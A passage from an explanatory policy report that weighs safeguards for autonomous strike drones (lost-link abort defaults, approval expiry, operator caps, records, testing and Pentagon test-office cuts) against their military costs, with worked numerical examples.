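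The limit fails if the drone's position estimate is wrong. In the earlier navigation example, a small sensor error put a drone 1,800 metres off after ten minutes without satellite navigation. If that drone searches a circle of two-kilometre radius around the wrong centre, about 55 per cent of its search area lies outside the area its commander approved.

Restricting the drone to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC proposes, protects most civilian traffic, as far as the detector can recognise it. The rule also exempts the ordinary cars that soldiers in Ukraine often drive. An enemy that learned of the rule could move more ammunition in vans, which only piloted drones could then attack.

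### Following only what a person marked

Under a stricter rule, a drone that loses its link may continue only toward an object that a person marked and that it has tracked without interruption since. This keeps the choice of target with a person, but it can't correct the mistake if that person marked the wrong object.

Trackers often lose a moving vehicle for a moment, so someone must decide how long a gap can last before the track counts as broken. In a district with two civilian trucks per square kilometre, the area the marked truck could reach in three seconds contains an average of 0.007 other trucks, so a mix-up is very unlikely. The area it could reach in a minute contains nearly three. A limit of a few seconds would be sensible there, but could be too long on a crowded street.

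The enemy can exploit this rule with smoke or a row of trees. It also prevents strikes on any target that the pilot could not see and mark before jamming cut the link.

### What aborting by default would cost

A drone that always aborts when it loses contact never attacks when no one can call it off. If 40 of every 100 drones lose contact before impact, the army gives up as many as 40 attacks. The benefit depends on what those drones would otherwise have hit.

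Suppose each of the 40 drones would have searched for its approved target, which is still in the area and is the only military truck there. As in the earlier example, the detector flags 95 per cent of military trucks and 5 per cent of civilian ones, and the drone attacks one flagged truck at random. For simplicity, every drone hits the truck it attacks.

| Civilian trucks in view | Approved trucks hit | Civilian trucks hit | Military hits given up per civilian hit avoided |
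|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 0 | No civilian hits to avoid |
| 2 | 36 | 2 | About 18 |
| 20 | 24 | 15 | About 1.5 |
| 100 | 7 | 33 | About 0.2 |

In an empty area, aborting gives up 38 hits and spares no civilians. With 100 civilian trucks in view, it gives up seven hits and prevents 33 attacks on civilian trucks, which would also have wasted 33 drones. The law sets no fixed ratio for weighing military hits against civilian ones. But a commander who expects 15 of 40 drones to strike civilian trucks could hardly claim to be directing them at military targets.

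The army may recover some of the 40 lost attacks by trying again. If 60 per cent of links hold, 100 completed attacks take about 167 launches. Jajcay's team used $500 of material per flight, and at that rate the extra 67 drones would cost about $33,000. Trying again won't help if the same jammer is still beside the target. A fibre-optic cable or a relay would then help more, because fewer drones would lose contact.

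The army can also combine this default with the rule on marked objects. Suppose pilots had marked the truck before the link failed in 28 of the 40 cases, and the tracker kept hold of it in 21 of those. Those 21 drones can continue, and the other 19 abort. Letting the 19 search instead would add about 18 military hits in an empty area, or about 11 military and 7 civilian hits with 20 civilian trucks in view. Searching is therefore easiest to justify where commanders have strong, recent evidence that no civilians are present.

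### Approvals that expire

An expiry time cancels an old approval unless a person renews it. If there is a constant chance p each minute that the reasons for an attack stop holding, the longest time for which they keep a 95 per cent chance of still holding is

t = ln 0.95 ÷ ln(1 − p)

With the invented rates used earlier, that gives about five minutes for a truck on a rural road, one minute on a market street and eight and a half hours for a warship at sea. The time should be counted from when the sensor took the picture, because the evidence is already ageing before anyone approves the attack.

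If an approval expired after five minutes, a drone flying at 30 metres a second could cover only nine kilometres before it lapsed. For more distant targets, crews would have to launch from closer or ask for a new approval on the way, which can be slow. Steckler reports that American pilots described waiting five minutes for clearance to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. With waits like these, many approvals would lapse before anyone renewed them. Staff might then renew them automatically or set the expiry time to match the longest flight, and either habit would leave the rule with little effect.

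### A cap on one person's decisions

A cap protects the time a person has for each decision, so it should count the decisions that are due at the same time. The 12 drones that arrived within 30 seconds in the earlier example would need four operators. At ten minutes per target, seven people would have been needed to review the 40 suggestions in the invented strike within the hour.

With a cap on approvals, the army needs more staff or has to spread the attacks out, which makes them less of a surprise. Staffing on this scale is possible in a long war, since Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. But the cap is ineffective if an orchestrator bundles 12 attacks into one task that needs only a single approval.

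### Records that name a person and a version

Records can't undo a mistaken strike, but they can show what went wrong and who could have prevented it. A useful record would include the evidence the approver saw, the lost-contact setting and who chose it, and the version of each model involved. If targeting software counts as a weapon in its own right, as CSIS argues, the record has to cover the versions running in the data centre and at the command post as well as on the drone.

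The drone would have to send essential data, such as a picture of the marked object, before it loses the link and explodes. This takes little transmission capacity, but the signal can help the enemy find the drone, and investigators would still know nothing about the flight after the link was lost.

Such records should reveal what the Pentagon's 2012 directive, as quoted by FAS, called an "unintended engagement", which damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". The Senate draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because each time a pilot rejects a civilian car that the software has flagged, the army learns something about the detector's error rate without anyone getting hurt.

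### What a test must show

Before a drone is allowed to choose its own targets, testers need to know how often it attacks the wrong thing. Showing that its error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 attacks without a mistake, as noted earlier, or about 475 with one mistake. The result applies only to the conditions tested. Three kinds of weather over four kinds of terrain make 12 combinations, and testing each one separately would take about 3,600 attacks. Testers could simulate most of these attacks if enough real flights confirmed that the simulator predicts real errors.

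GovAI wants the Pentagon to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human decision-making standards in harsh conditions. Human performance is a fairer standard than perfection, because pilots make mistakes too, but applying it requires figures on how often pilots hit the wrong target, which armies rarely publish.

Testers also have to check that the safeguards work when other things fail. They should cut the link and satellite navigation at the worst moment, put decoys beside real vehicles, and ask the crew to predict what the drone will do next. American law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Steckler writes that limited early testing left the Switchblade drone unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly.

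A test result doesn't stay valid after the software changes. The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, missions or intended targets change substantially. But it exempts munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers until impact may therefore need no review under the directive, which gives an army that wants to field drones quickly a reason to keep the pilot.

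Testing takes money and time. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that it accounts for 15 per cent of the development cost of guided weapons. Ukraine has cut its testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that the risk of faulty equipment didn't worry the troops: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That makes sense when a cheap drone crashes, but it is a poor rule for a drone that picks its own targets, because the first sign of a fault may be a mistaken strike on a bus, and without video the unit may never learn of it.

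### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the independent Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, shows how far the office shrank.

| | Before the order | After |
|---|---|---|
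| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts for land warfare | 19 (May 2025) | 4 (June 2025), then 5 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

The office went from about three programmes per post to nearly four, even after it dropped a third of its list. The cuts were only part of the reason the list shrank. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

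The office also relies on outside analysts. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that the Pentagon ended all of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for the office. GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Drones may be among the least scrutinised weapons, because the Pentagon buys many new systems through faster routes. In 2024, the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of one such route, the middle tier of acquisition. By February 2026, its oversight list included just 15 programmes from this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff fear that the armed services could use the route to avoid some tests.

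The American armed services have their own testers for drones, but those testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons. The Senate draft would make the independent office check that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", while the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new four-star headquarters for drones is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. At one full attack every working day, testers would need about 14 years to complete the 3,600 attacks in the example. Parallel tests and simulation could shorten that greatly, but simulation requires staff who can judge its quality.

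### An enemy without limits

Many officers would object that an enemy who ignores all these rules will win. Russia has probably already fielded a drone that selects its own targets, and if an army's drones always turn back near a jammer, its enemy can learn to stop them with jammers. Steckler, who wants to keep the Pentagon's testing, accepts that for a country fighting for survival, fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon.

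Limits do prevent some hits on military targets, but that is a weaker argument for dropping them everywhere, because they prevent the most hits in empty areas, where commanders can most safely relax them. On a road full of civilian trucks, an army without limits would waste most of its drones. An army can let drones search for targets over a stretch of front that civilians have left and forbid it over a town 20 kilometres behind.

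An enemy can also exploit weapons that lack safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth about the revision of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems into hitting friendly troops or local civilians, leading host countries to close their bases or airspace to American forces. In that case, a few well-placed decoys could harm American forces more than shooting down the drones would.

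Soldiers also have to trust a weapon before they will use it. A defence official told Steckler in an interview that the captain of an American warship facing Houthi forces in 2024 delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. With good testing, the captain might have accepted the update sooner.

An agreement that bound both sides would answer the objection better, but compliance would be hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a nuclear treaty measured neutrons from Soviet warheads to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Two identical drones could have different settings for what to do when they lose contact, and a crew could change those settings after an inspection. For now,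 an army has to justify its limits by their value to itself and to nearby civilians, without counting on the enemy to adopt them.

### Limits that a crew can switch off

The same weakness exists within an army. If aborting is only a setting, a crew under fire can change it. Ukrainian units already adapt software to handmade drones, which Steckler says takes hours of engineering, so a determined unit would have little trouble changing the setting.

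The army can make the limit harder to remove and any removal easier to detect. It could require a second person's authorisation, record every change, and prevent the drone from arming if its software doesn't match the approved version. These measures work against a crew in a hurry and give commanders evidence for discipline afterwards, but they don't work when the commanders themselves want the limit removed.

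Leaving target-detection software off the drone is more reliable than installing it and switching it off. A drone with a tracker but no detector can follow a truck that the pilot has marked, but it can't search for trucks on its own. The detector can run at the ground station instead, where it helps the pilot for as long as the link works. Without the link, the drone can't carry out any attack that requires searching, even in empty areas where searching might be acceptable. A unit could still install a detector later, but that would be harder to explain as a mistake than changing a setting would be.

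Armies already depend on rules that soldiers can break, including the rule against shooting prisoners. A limit that crews can remove still protects people wherever crews obey it, and a record of who removed it makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

### Defence against incoming drones

Most of these safeguards would work badly for a system that shoots down attacking drones. A strike drone that aborts lets a target such as a truck escape, but if an interceptor aborts because it has lost contact, the incoming drone may kill the people the interceptor was protecting. The sensible default for an interceptor that loses contact is therefore often to continue, within limits that people set in advance.

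The likely mistakes also differ, because the intended target is a machine with nobody aboard and the greatest danger is to crewed aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Limits on height, speed and sector, and a way to recognise friendly aircraft, can reduce this risk and hamper the defence less than making a person approve each shot. Debris can still fall on people below.

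American policy already treats the two cases differently. The Pentagon's directive exempts supervised systems from its senior review when they defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment. Similarly, human crews may return fire in self-defence without the usual clearance. Steckler asks whether an autonomous system can ever act in self-defence, and notes that no rules of engagement yet cover this.

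The Pentagon is also speeding up its purchases of these defences. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a further memo meant to reform how the Pentagon approves weapons that can take out drones. Speed is easier to justify here than for strike drones, because waiting leaves troops exposed.

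The exception could spread if officials describe both kinds of weapon as just "autonomous". Just Security warns that treating such categories as interchangeable can lead to dangerous oversights when armies deploy the weapons. The hardest case is the crew that launched the incoming drone. Attacking the crew may also protect the base, but they are people several kilometres away who might surrender or be standing among civilians. A system that may shoot down the drone without human approval should still need a person's decision before it attacks the crew.
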